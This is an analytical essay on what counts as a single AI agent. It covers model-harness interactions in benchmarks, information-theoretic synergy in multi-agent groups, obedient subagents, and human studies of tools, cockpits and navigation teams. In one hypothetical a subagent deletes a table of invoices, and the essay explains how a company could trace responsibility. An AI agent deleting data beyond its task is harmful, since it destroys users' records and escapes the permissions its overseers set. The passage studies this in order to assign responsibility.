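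Wang and colleagues found something similar in larger models. On two of their four kinds of task, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses on questions that the model answered in every harness. The proportion of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Many harness effects therefore come from runs that stall, overflow or end early, which helps explain why the effects were small for capable models in well-tested products. But Starace's result for Claude Opus 4.7 shows that capable models are not always less sensitive to the harness, and Wang and Huang say their own data cannot settle how the effect changes with model size.

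### Why the pairing is better evidence than the average

A harness can have a large average effect without being part of the agent. A faster test server might help every coding agent about equally, and most people would still call it a resource. If a harness added 10 points to every model's score, we could also call it good equipment and measure its value without knowing which model would use it.

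This description doesn't hold when the harness and the model interact, because the value of the harness then depends on the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues found such an interaction with Claude and GPT. The table shows how many of the 63 command-line tasks each pair of model and harness solved.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
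| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude's average is 3.5 tasks below the overall average, and the average for OpenHands is 2.5 above it. If these effects simply added up, Claude in OpenHands would solve

31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30

tasks. It solved 36, and each of the other three pairs also differs from its prediction by six tasks. On average, OpenHands is better than PI by five tasks, but this average describes neither model. Claude solves 17 more tasks in OpenHands, while GPT solves seven fewer.

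The interaction between model and harness accounts for about two thirds of the variation in these four scores, and the average effect of the harness accounts for only 11%. In the nine scores that Zhang and colleagues published, the average effect of the harness accounts for about 88% and the interaction for 9%. Zhang and colleagues' harnesses have the larger average effect, but they behave more like equipment that helps every model. Li, Zhou and colleagues' results are better evidence for treating model and harness as a unit, because neither a ranking of models nor a ranking of harnesses would predict which pair does best.

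Such a model and harness form one effective agent under the prediction test, because facts about each alone are not enough to predict what they do together.

A ceiling on scores can look like an interaction between harness and model. If a model already solves 95% of the tasks, no harness can add more than 5 points, so a good harness will seem to suit weaker models better. The evidence for an interaction is stronger when two harnesses swap rank from one model to another, because a ceiling can shrink a harness's lead but can't reverse it. Chance can also look like an interaction. In Wang and colleagues' results, rerun variation of 18% would by itself produce an apparent interaction of about 6%, half of the 12% they report.

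Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only one run per task, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's hardest tasks, two runs of the same 63 tasks would disagree on about eight, and their totals would typically differ by about three. The gap between Claude and GPT changed by 24 tasks between OpenHands and PI, so variation that small could not plausibly explain the reversal.

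A more serious problem is that models and harnesses both interact with tasks. For four of the five models that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another, but nobody would conclude that a benchmark is part of an agent. An interaction shows that we need to know both factors to predict the result, which does not by itself make both part of the agent. The harness has a better claim to be part of the agent than the task does, because it stays with the model from one task to the next. A pairing that works well across different tasks is therefore especially good evidence for including the harness. Kimi K3 did best in a harness called openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

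The billing company could check its own agent by running two models in two harnesses on past bugs, repeating each combination several times. If one harness helps both models about equally, the company can choose a model and a harness separately. If each model does better in a different harness, the company should test and replace the model and harness together.

Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that separating the model from the harness is artificial, since people always use them together. They agree that this describes agents in use, but reply that anyone comparing models has to isolate the model's contribution. Both positions are reasonable. Someone predicting what the billing agent will do should consider the model and harness together, while a company choosing a model to rent needs to know how each model performs in the harnesses it might use.

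### The Cartesian cut

The same harness can help one model and hinder another, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests an explanation based on where control is located. The "cut" is the boundary between a trained model and the software that runs it. The name refers to the philosopher René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate, but the paper makes no claim about minds and uses the term only to describe how engineers divide control.

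In most current agents, the harness controls memory, permissions, retries and stopping, and the model can take these into account only if the harness puts them into text. If the billing agent's harness blocks deletions but the prompt does not mention this, nothing in the model's input shows the block until a deletion fails. The model can also act only through text, because the harness acts only on output it can parse.

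In a brain, the circuits that make predictions have dense connections to those that select actions, store memories and correct errors, whereas an agent's model and harness exchange only the information that someone has arranged to put in writing. The paper argues that this narrow connection makes agents sensitive to small changes in a prompt, a tool description or the format of a memory. The same connection lets developers log what passes through it, restrict the tools and replace either the model or the harness.

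In one failure that Li, Zhou and colleagues traced, the model could diagnose a problem only after the harness reported it as text. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in two harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, it started an image editor with a script that never told the program to quit. PI has no default time limit for commands, so the model received no further information and the task ended at its 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what was wrong, found that the editor had already saved the image, and finished in 11 minutes.

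GPT-6 Astra needs this help less. In PI, it set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its commands in the benchmarks that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined. Interrupting a stuck command is therefore largely the model's job in one model-harness pair and the harness's job in another. This may partly explain why GPT does well in a minimal harness and Kimi does not.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that planning can also depend on the combination of model and harness. They removed a planning tool and the display that showed the current plan at every step. On the hospital web tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 18% to zero, and the model typically gave up much sooner. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate did not change. For this behaviour, there is a strong case for counting the planning tool as part of the effective agent built on GPT-OSS, but not as part of the one built on Qwen.

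### Where this puts the agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that debates about extended minds usually concern aids such as notebooks and calculators. In a language-model agent, the functions outside the model include memory and much of the process of selecting and carrying out actions, so it is misleading to think of the harness as an aid used by a complete agent. The billing agent's model can write a tool call, but it needs a harness to run the call and return the result. The harness needs the model to supply the actions it carries out. The smallest unit that chooses actions based on what it observes is therefore the model plus at least the part of the harness that runs the loop.

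This doesn't make every feature of the harness part of the agent. A feature that records logs for the company may not affect what the agent does, and others may be easy to replace. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual results on the 45 hardest tasks. The model could evidently do the same work with the tools that remained.

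### When the model learns the harness's work

Developers increasingly train models on long sequences of tool calls and reward them for good results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that this training can move control from the harness into the model, which learns when to use a tool, when to stop and how to recover from an error. The harness may still run every call, but it makes fewer of the decisions.

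If models took over enough of the harness's functions, the harness would be more like the motors and sensors that Sutton and Barto place outside a robot's boundary, and we would expect the choice of harness to matter less. A company could test whether a model has taken over a function, such as the time limit on commands, by switching it off in the harness and seeing whether the model does the job itself.

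Training can also do the opposite and make a model depend on one harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. A model may learn when to edit a file, but also to expect an editing tool with a certain name and format. More of the control is then in the model, but the model and harness are harder to separate.

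Training can't replace permissions, because a model that has learned not to delete files could still delete them. The billing company would have good reason to keep that rule in the harness however careful the model became. Training can teach a model when to write a note and what to put in it, but the agent still has to store what it discovers during use outside the model.

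## Experiments on groups of agents: one agent or many

A model and its harness cannot act without each other, which is a good reason to count them as one agent. A subagent, however, has its own context window and tools, and can act without the agent that started it. For example, the billing agent's subagent could list the places in the code that compute a due date just as well if a programmer had given it the job. The subagent might be part of the main agent, or it might be a second agent that works for the main agent.

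Groups without a leader raise the same question. Suppose the billing company starts ten copies of its agent as equals and assigns them all the same bug to fix. The company may have ten agents, or one larger agent with ten parts. The copies form one effective agent for a given behaviour if we have to treat them as a unit to predict that behaviour. Researchers have looked for such units by measuring information and by removing or replacing members.

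### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose one of these agents rewrites the code that saves dates to a file, and another rewrites the code that reads them. Each tosses a coin to choose day-first or month-first, and the tests pass only if the two formats match. The two choices together give one bit of information about whether the tests will pass, which is enough to settle it, while either choice alone gives none. Information that only the combination provides is called *synergy*. This pattern is called exclusive-or because the result depends only on whether the two choices differ.

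If both agents have instead read the payment terms in the company database, you can predict the due date from what either one knows, and the other adds nothing. This is *redundancy*. Information that only one agent carries is *unique*. For two agents in states X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

The date formats give one bit of synergy and nothing else, while the payment terms give one bit of redundancy and nothing else.

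*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that a group's behaviour is more than the sum of its parts only if the group has synergy about outcomes that matter to the task. Identical agents that behave identically can provide only redundant information, so the company's ten copies would have little synergy until something made them differ. But synergy is not enough to make two agents one, because the agents that chose the date formats had synergy without ever exchanging a message. Their synergy comes entirely from a test that compares their choices.

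### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round of a guessing game, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

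The group can lose even if each agent plays well. Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents guess 20, their total of 200 is too low, and if they all move to 21, their total of 210 is too high. Agents that follow the same rule can swing between these totals forever. One way to win is for three agents to guess 21 and seven to guess 20, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three randomised conditions. Plain groups received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In persona groups, each agent also had a name, a job and a personality. Agents in theory-of-mind groups had personas too, and were also told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

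For each agent and round, Riedl calculated how far the guess was from an equal share of the target and classed it as high or low. The analysis then asked:

- whether two agents' present guesses carry synergy about their next two guesses;
- whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses do;
- how much three agents' guesses together predict about the group's next error, and whether the third adds anything to the best pair.

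With V for the group's error and X_k for agent k's guess, the score for total error is

I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k,now; V_next).

A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative one does not rule it out, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. If the error carries one bit about its next value and each of the ten agents carries that same bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

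Riedl also calculated the measures on shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the total the same but destroys any lasting roles. Shuffling the rounds in short blocks breaks up longer patterns over time. A group's score is meaningful only if it is higher than the scores from the shuffled data.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
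| What three agents' guesses predict about the next error | No more than chance | No more than chance | Clearly more than chance |
| Lasting differences between agents | In many groups | In more groups | In the most groups |

The evidence from total error is weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups passed that test individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But the typical score was still higher than in the shuffled data in all three conditions, so there may be a small effect that is hard to detect in any one group.

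### Why synergy did not win the game

How often groups won did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Because groups that kept failing had more time to develop complicated patterns, Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds only and adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished earlier.

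A group might need both synergy and redundancy to reach the target of 203. Suppose you need to know two agents' guesses to predict what either will do next. The agents have synergy, but the total may get no closer to 203. Redundancy can provide a common direction, because all the agents respond to the same feedback and move towards the target together. With redundancy alone, they swing between 200 and 210, so they also need different roles to hit 203 exactly.

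Theory-of-mind groups seem to have had more of this common direction. Three agents' guesses predicted the next error, but no better than the best pair's guesses did, which suggests that the agents' information overlapped. Riedl also tested whether the instruction improved success indirectly by raising synergy, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Such an effect would fit poorly with another finding, that these groups showed significant synergy least often.

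Results from other models don't clearly support the instruction either. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60% of plain groups, 75% of persona groups and 71% of theory-of-mind groups won. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, which is impossible for someone guessing alone but normal when other agents change their guesses too.

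The agents in this game affect each other only through the feedback. If the ten form one agent, there is as much reason to include the program that adds up their guesses and reports the result as there is to include the harness in the billing agent.

### How far to trust the measurements

Riedl and Rosas describe the change in the theory-of-mind groups as a move from chaos to stability. Their measure, Total Stability, is the information that three agents carry about the group's next error, divided by the uncertainty in that error. It was near zero in plain and persona groups and much higher in theory-of-mind groups. But Riedl sorted the errors into two classes that were about equally common, so the uncertainty is about one bit and dividing by it changes almost nothing. The measure also reflects predictability rather than stability. A group that swung regularly between 200 and 210 would be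 predictable without settling, although the comparison with shuffled blocks should remove much of that pattern.

The amount of synergy can depend on how one defines it. The equation for two agents has four unknown parts, but the measurable mutual information fixes only three combinations of them, so researchers have to add a rule to calculate synergy. Suppose the company releases an edit only if two agents both approve it, and each decides by a coin toss. Their votes together carry 0.81 bits of information about the release, and each vote alone carries 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another rule counts as synergy only the information one could reveal about the release without revealing anything about either vote. Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.31 bits of synergy under that rule.

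They acknowledge that the theory also does not specify which parts, outcome or time step to use. They also acknowledge that estimates need a lot of data and tend to be too high. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more agents, so Riedl used pairs and trios.

Riedl's own checks gave different results depending on such choices. When Riedl sorted guesses into three classes instead of two and removed steady trends over time, plain and persona groups still showed synergy in pairs, but theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead subtracted what agents would do if each searched mechanically by itself, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl sensibly prefers the second correction because it isolates coordination, but since the two corrections gave opposite patterns, we should not rely much on which condition had the most synergy.

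Randomly assigning the prompts shows that they changed how the groups behaved, but not that the agents in a group responded to each other, since nobody changed one agent's guess to see what the rest would do. Riedl and Rosas likewise warn that synergy found in a record of behaviour differs from synergy under intervention and does not reveal the mechanism that produced it.

### Removing and replacing members

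To measure synergy by intervention, an experimenter can compare a group's score with both of two agents, with only one of them, and with neither:

interaction = score with both − score with only A − score with only B + score with neither.

If the group succeeds only when it has both agents, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either agent alone is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes a score of this kind for teams of two or three simple learning agents, where removing an agent means making it act at random. The paper describes negative scores as interference or redundancy, but its published formula has the opposite sign and gives −1 to two agents that are both necessary, so anyone using it would need to reverse the sign.

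Removing an agent shows whether a team needs its role, while replacing the agent's model shows whether it matters which model fills that role. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in several kinds of team, including teams with an orchestrator, a lead agent that divides up the work and writes the final answer. For a team with an orchestrator playing a crafting game, the paper measured how evenly importance was spread across the agents, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The score was 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when they were given a different model but kept their roles, instructions and tools.

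In an office-work benchmark, two agents had the same role, and adding the second did not improve results. Removing one agent at a time from the full team therefore made agents with duplicate roles look unimportant, just as deleting either of two identical notes would make that note look useless. When a language model was asked to imagine the removal instead, its predictions for the crafting game were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success where the real team failed.

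Other experiments change a team that is already at work. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three Qwen models together, then replaced the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a newer 8-billion-parameter one. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the new model on 500 examples. The remaining models may have adapted to the one that was replaced, or the new model may not have followed the team's conventions. In either case, the team's performance depended on how well its members suited one another, as with models and harnesses.

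A group can also keep working after losing a member if something reassigns that member's work. *MA-Mesh* (2026) introduced faults into teams doing web-development tasks. Accuracy was 49.8% when the software could pass a failed agent's role to another agent, and 4.1% when it could not. If such a team is one agent, the recovery software is an essential part of it.

Agents sometimes cover for a missing agent without special software, but not reliably. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), one model in the group kept crashing, and the researchers counted 166 occasions when other agents noted its absence, took over its work or shared it out. In the standard set-up, there were 13 such responses across 6 of the 21 runs, and 8 of them only noted the absence. There were none when the prompt left out the group context or did not make the agents aware of their peers.

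A more unified group does not necessarily perform better. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams did substantially worse than their best member, even when they were told which member was the expert and urged to defer to it.

The billing company could test its ten equal agents with a design from *MeshHeal* (2026), in which two agents switch to a weaker model halfway through a stream of 504 tasks but keep their names, declared abilities and connections. If the other agents then rely on those two less, they are responding to what the two do and not just to their labels.

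### The obedient subagent

Synergy measures can miss obedience, a very close relationship between two agents. Suppose the main billing agent tosses a coin to choose one of two folders and tells its subagent to search that folder, and the subagent always complies. Either the instruction or the subagent's plan alone is enough to predict which folder the subagent will search, so the two are redundant and there is no synergy.

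A test of control leads to a different conclusion, because changing the instruction always changes what the subagent does. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, an ordinary subagent is outside the main agent because the main agent cannot choose the subagent's response. That reason no longer applies if the subagent always obeys and nobody else can direct it.

| Pair of agents | Redundancy | Synergy | Does changing one agent's choice or information change the other's? |
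|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent and obedient subagent | 1 bit | 0 | Yes, if one changes the main agent's instruction |
| Two agents that read the same payment terms | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Two agents whose date formats must match | 0 | 1 bit | No |

The information measures are the same for the obedient subagent and the two readers, so only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. The agents with the date formats have as much synergy as two one-bit choices can have about one result, but they don't influence each other. So neither synergy nor redundancy shows whether one agent controls another.

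The billing agent's real subagent doesn't follow the main agent this closely. It chooses which files to open, and its summary contains facts that the main agent did not have. Predicting which file it will open next requires knowing what is in its own context window, so it is a separate effective agent for that behaviour. Predicting the final edit may require both the subagent's list of places in the code and the payment terms that the main agent looked up, so there is a better case for treating the two as one agent when explaining the edit.

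This distinction also helps if the subagent deletes a table of invoices and the company wants to know which agent was responsible. The company could restore the original files on a test system and run the subagent 100 times with the same instruction, then 100 times with a harmless one. If the subagent deletes the table in 95 runs with the original instruction and none with the harmless one, the main agent's instruction explains the deletion. If it deletes the table about equally often with both, the fault is in the subagent or its harness. If it deletes the table in only three runs, all with the original instruction, then the instruction made the deletion possible, but events during the subagent's own run explain most of it.

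## Experiments and field studies of people, tools and crews

People remember earlier trials, so researchers cannot repeat an experiment on them a hundred times from the same starting point, as a company can with a coding agent. Researchers instead disturb a tool briefly, compare groups, or record what happens when something breaks. But people offer evidence that coding agents cannot yet provide, because pilots and navigators have used the same kinds of tool for decades.

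### A mouse that stops working properly

The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that people who are hammering smoothly attend to what they are building and hardly notice the hammer until something goes wrong, for instance if the hammer is too heavy for the job. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) looked for a matching change in how people move.

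Six students each played six one-minute rounds of a computer game. They used a mouse to steer a pointer and herd a fleeing dot, trying to keep it near the middle of the screen. They also counted backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through each round, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds, then worked normally again. A marker on one finger recorded the hand's movements.

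Nobody's hand moves perfectly smoothly. Dotov and colleagues measured whether the small irregularities in its sideways acceleration were related to earlier ones:

1. Add up the accelerations to get a running total, and divide it into blocks of n measurements.
2. Subtract the best-fitting straight line from each block, and find the typical size, F(n), of what is left.
3. Repeat this with blocks of other lengths, and find the exponent α for which F(n) grows in proportion to n^α.

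If the irregularities are unrelated to each other, α is 0.5, and blocks four times as long leave twice as much variation. An α above 0.5 means the irregularities are correlated over time. If α is 1, a pattern known as pink noise, blocks four times as long leave four times as much variation.

The average exponent was clearly above 0.5 before and after the disturbance. It fell significantly during the disturbance, to a level only just distinguishable from 0.5. Dotov and colleagues had aimed for a complete change to unrelated irregularities but got a partial one. They argue that Heidegger's description would suggest a partial change, because the mouse still worked to some extent.

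Their interpretation depends on a theory that systems whose parts continually alter each other's behaviour produce pink noise, while chains of separate modules with fixed jobs do not. If the theory is right, the player and the working mouse formed one such system, and the disturbance partly broke it up, so that the mouse became a problem the player had to solve.

In a second experiment, the disturbance lasted six seconds and the researchers measured how fast people counted. The nine people with usable results counted more slowly during the disturbance and recovered afterwards, which suggests that the mouse had started to take up their attention. This matters to philosophers because, as *The Over-Extended Mind?* explains, supporters of extended cognition often require that people use a tool without thinking about how they use it. But Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked attention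 only indirectly. The disturbance also made the dot harder to control, which alone could have slowed the counting.

Adams and Aizawa could accept all these measurements and still deny that the mouse was part of the player. A rower's strokes change when the current becomes rough, but the river is not part of the rower. The experiment shows that hand and mouse were closely coupled, but concluding that they formed a single system also requires the theory about pink noise.

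The fall in the exponent also has a simpler explanation. The experimenters made the pointer jump at random, and a hand trying to correct random jumps will move more randomly wherever the boundary of the system lies. A useful control would leave the mouse undisturbed and make the dot jump instead. If the exponent fell just as much, the measure would not distinguish the tool from the thing the player was using it on.

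The same doubt would apply to the billing agent. If its notes file started returning garbled text, the agent would probably stop working on due dates and try to find out what was wrong. It would do the same if the company database or the web search returned garbled text, so this reaction would not distinguish constituents from resources.

### Lists that change behind people's backs

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, ran three experiments in which people saved lists of words in a computer file and later used the file to recall them. On one trial, the experimenters secretly added a new word to the file.

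People rarely noticed the added word, and many later remembered it as part of the original list. In the University of Waterloo's *How 'offloading' information could expose our memories to manipulation*, Risko says that seeing the altered files led many people "to form memories for that information". Correcting the file afterwards would therefore not necessarily have corrected their memories.

People may accept an altered list because they trust the file, which would resemble the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers require of Otto's notebook. But they may also accept it because they remember too little of the original list to notice the change.

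Good evidence shows that people remember less when they expect to be able to consult a file. *Let it go*, a paper about reminders, describes experiments in which everyone wrote down a list of words but nobody could consult it during the test. People who had expected to have the list remembered fewer words than people who knew from the start that they would not. Kelly, a co-author of several of these studies, reports that the difference is often at least 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means about 79% of people who expected no help did better than the average person who expected it.

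Expecting to have a store therefore changes what people remember, which is an example of what Heersmink calls transformation. Otto's notebook would pass a version of the two-way test in which Otto changes the notebook by writing in it, and relying on the notebook changes what he learns. The altered lists also show that the people who rely most on a store are the least able to check it.

Endorsement can be partial. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) altered people's files twice. People were less likely to accept the second alteration if the experimenters had told them about the first. In a related thesis, *Susceptibility to External Memory Store Manipulation*, Pereira (2021) reports that people were also less susceptible when they knew the file would be unavailable later, presumably because they tried harder to learn the words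 themselves.

If what belongs to a mind depends on automatic endorsement, a single warning could remove a file from someone's mind without changing the file. People can lose confidence in their own memories too, for example when a friend proves that they have misremembered a holiday. Endorsement therefore describes how someone currently uses a memory store, and an experimenter who measures it again after the first known error may get a different result. The billing company could test this by telling its agent that somebody has edited the notes, then counting how often the agent verifies a line before acting on it.

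These experiments are strong evidence about cause, because the experimenters changed the file and knew what the original list had been. They are weaker evidence about ordinary life, because people had no personal stake in the words and used the file only briefly. Someone who has kept a diary for ten years might notice a sentence in it that they did not write.

### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

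Evidence about long-established tools has to come from outside the laboratory. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how two pilots slow a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 for landing.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly without losing lift, the crew has to extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the wing's shape. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Extending the panels too late risks a loss of lift, and extending them too early puts strain on them, so the crew needs the right speeds at the right moments. One pilot flies and the other assists:

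1. About half an hour before landing, the assisting pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds.
2. The assisting pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud.
3. Both pilots slide small plastic markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their own airspeed dials. For this weight, the bugs go at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots, and the last of these is the landing speed.
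4. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next wing setting. The assisting pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
5. Before landing, each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with each other and with the card.

Once the bugs are in place, neither pilot has to keep the numbers in mind. They only have to see whether the needle is near a bug and know which wing setting goes with it. Hutchins therefore describes the bugs as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". He rejects the usual description of them as memory aids because they don't improve the pilots' own memories.

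Pilots also use one marker in a way its designers had not planned. The marker, an orange bug, shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. The assisting pilot must call out any difference of more than five knots from the target, and can spot one without arithmetic by checking whether the needle still points at some part of the bug.

In the cockpit, the booklet of speed cards resembles the billing agent's company database, because the crew reads it on every flight and never changes it. The speed bugs resemble the agent's notes file, because the crew sets them for each landing and acts on them later. A two-way test that compares contents would count the bugs as part of the system but would not support counting the booklet. Hutchins counts both and calls the booklet the cockpit's long-term memory.

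This difference arises because Hutchins chose the boundary before starting. He takes the whole cockpit as his unit and traces how information moves from the weight display to the wings. He makes a good case that this unit is useful for prediction, since someone who knew everything about the two pilots' memories but nothing about cards and bugs could not explain how the wings get the right shape at the right speed. He does not show that the cockpit is the only suitable unit, or that a system that remembers is also an agent with its own goals.

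The account also combines many flights into one, which leaves out the variation between them. Hutchins explains what the speed bugs contribute by comparing the cockpit with an imagined one that has none. To measure their contribution, researchers would have to count crews' errors in a flight simulator with and without the bugs.

### A ship that lost its gyrocompass

Hutchins was recording the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, when an instrument failed as the crew was bringing the ship into San Diego. Nobody would cause such a failure on a large ship in a harbour for an experiment. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the whole team as a system that computes the ship's position, and uses the failure to study how such a system changes.

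In *Review Symposium*, a set of separate reviews of Hutchins's book, Bazerman (1996) describes the normal routine for fixing the ship's position. Up to ten people repeat it about every three minutes, and nobody follows every part at once. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight a total of three landmarks through instruments called alidades. Each alidade has a scale connected to the gyrocompass, which points to true north, so the sailors can read the landmarks' true bearings directly. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws the bearings as three lines on the chart, and the ship is in the small triangle where they cross.

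When an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, the team lost its direct reading of true bearings. The sailors could still sight the landmarks, but they could measure only the angle between each landmark and the ship's bow. To turn that angle into a true bearing, the team had to read the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and make two corrections:

true bearing = angle from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation.

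Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own metal, and variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north in that area. Easterly corrections are added and westerly ones subtracted. Suppose a lighthouse is 45° to the right of the bow, the compass shows a heading of 20°, the deviation is 3° west and the variation is 14° east. The true bearing is 45 + 20 − 3 + 14 = 76°.

| Part of the routine | With the gyrocompass | Without it |
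|---|---|---|
| Sighting a landmark | The sailor reads the true bearing | The sailor reads only the angle from the bow |
| Finding the ship's heading | The gyrocompass has already allowed for it | Someone reads the magnetic compass |
| Correcting for compass error | Not part of the sum | Someone adds deviation and variation |
| Logging and plotting | Recorder, plotter, log and chart | The same |

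The team had to fit the new sums into a routine that already left little spare time. Working out each bearing separately takes three additions, or nine for three landmarks. Adding the compass heading, deviation and variation first gives the ship's true heading, which is the same for all three. This takes two additions, and each landmark then needs one more, making five in all. The team therefore had to settle the order of the additions and who would do which part while the ship was still moving.

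*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the team searched rather chaotically before settling into a stable arrangement of the kind one would hope a designer might produce, though no one had designed all of it. The team members thought consciously about some parts of the solution, but the division of labour arose as individuals adapted to whatever was immediately in front of them. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

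If the boundary includes only the people, the breakdown gave them a harder task, whereas a system that also includes their instruments went on doing the same task with different parts. The second description better explains what stayed the same, such as the three lines on the chart and the plotter's job. It also suggests that a particular device can matter less to a system than the role it fills. The gyrocompass was as well integrated as any instrument on the bridge, yet the team replaced it with a compass, a table of corrections and some arithmetic.

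AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, attributes the navigation team's resilience to its members' overlapping knowledge, which made it easier for them to cover for each other. Hutchins later reanalysed videos of the ship to test whether part of this resilience comes from how navigators use their bodies in their work, an idea described in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*.

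On the ship, unlike in the mouse experiment, the disruption to a working routine lasted long enough for a new one to form. Hutchins also had recordings from before the breakdown, so the old and new routines can be compared. But the breakdown involved one team on one day, and there was no comparison ship on which everything worked. We cannot tell how much of the recovery was due to this team's skill, or whether most crews would have settled on the same arrangement.

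Smooth recovery is also not a reliable sign of a distributed system, because failures can be explained in the same way. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews, describes accidents involving two warships, the *USS Fitzgerald* and the *Helge Ingstad*, as failures of the whole system, since the instruments held enough information but the crews never turned it into a shared understanding of the danger. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both successes and failures needs to be tested in a way that could prove it wrong.

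### Groups that know who knows what

*Transactive memory* is an arrangement in which each member of a group remembers different things and knows whom to ask for the rest. Experiments can test whether a group's memory depends on its particular members by replacing them with equally capable newcomers. If it does, the group should perform worse after the change.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, studied 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. They paired each person with either their own partner or somebody else's. Each pair studied the same material without talking, and then each person recalled it alone. When the pairs could divide the material as they liked, couples remembered more between them than new pairs did. When the experimenters assigned topics, such as food to one person and history to the other, the new pairs did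 better than the couples.

This reversal makes the result more convincing, because couples who were simply more motivated should have done better under both conditions. More likely, each couple already had an unspoken division of labour, and the assigned one interfered with it.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble radios, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, everyone built a radio in a group of three. Groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1998), in *Training People to Work in Groups*, report that people who trained in one group and worked in another did no better than people who had trained alone. The benefit of training together was therefore specific to the colleagues they had trained with, rather than a general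 skill at teamwork.

Part of what such a group loses may be fairly easy to replace. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people separately and gave them written information about each other's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, so the written information apparently made up for much of the missing shared experience.

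Replacing only some members causes a different problem. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) found in *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* that the remaining members tended to keep their old division of labour even though it no longer suited the group, which made the group less efficient.

The experimenters decided who worked with whom, so these studies, unlike Hutchins's field studies, can attribute the losses to the change in membership. But most of the groups existed only briefly and had one simple task. The results also do not show that a group is a single agent. A person who loses a good colleague can still build a radio, though less well, whereas a model without its harness cannot edit a file.

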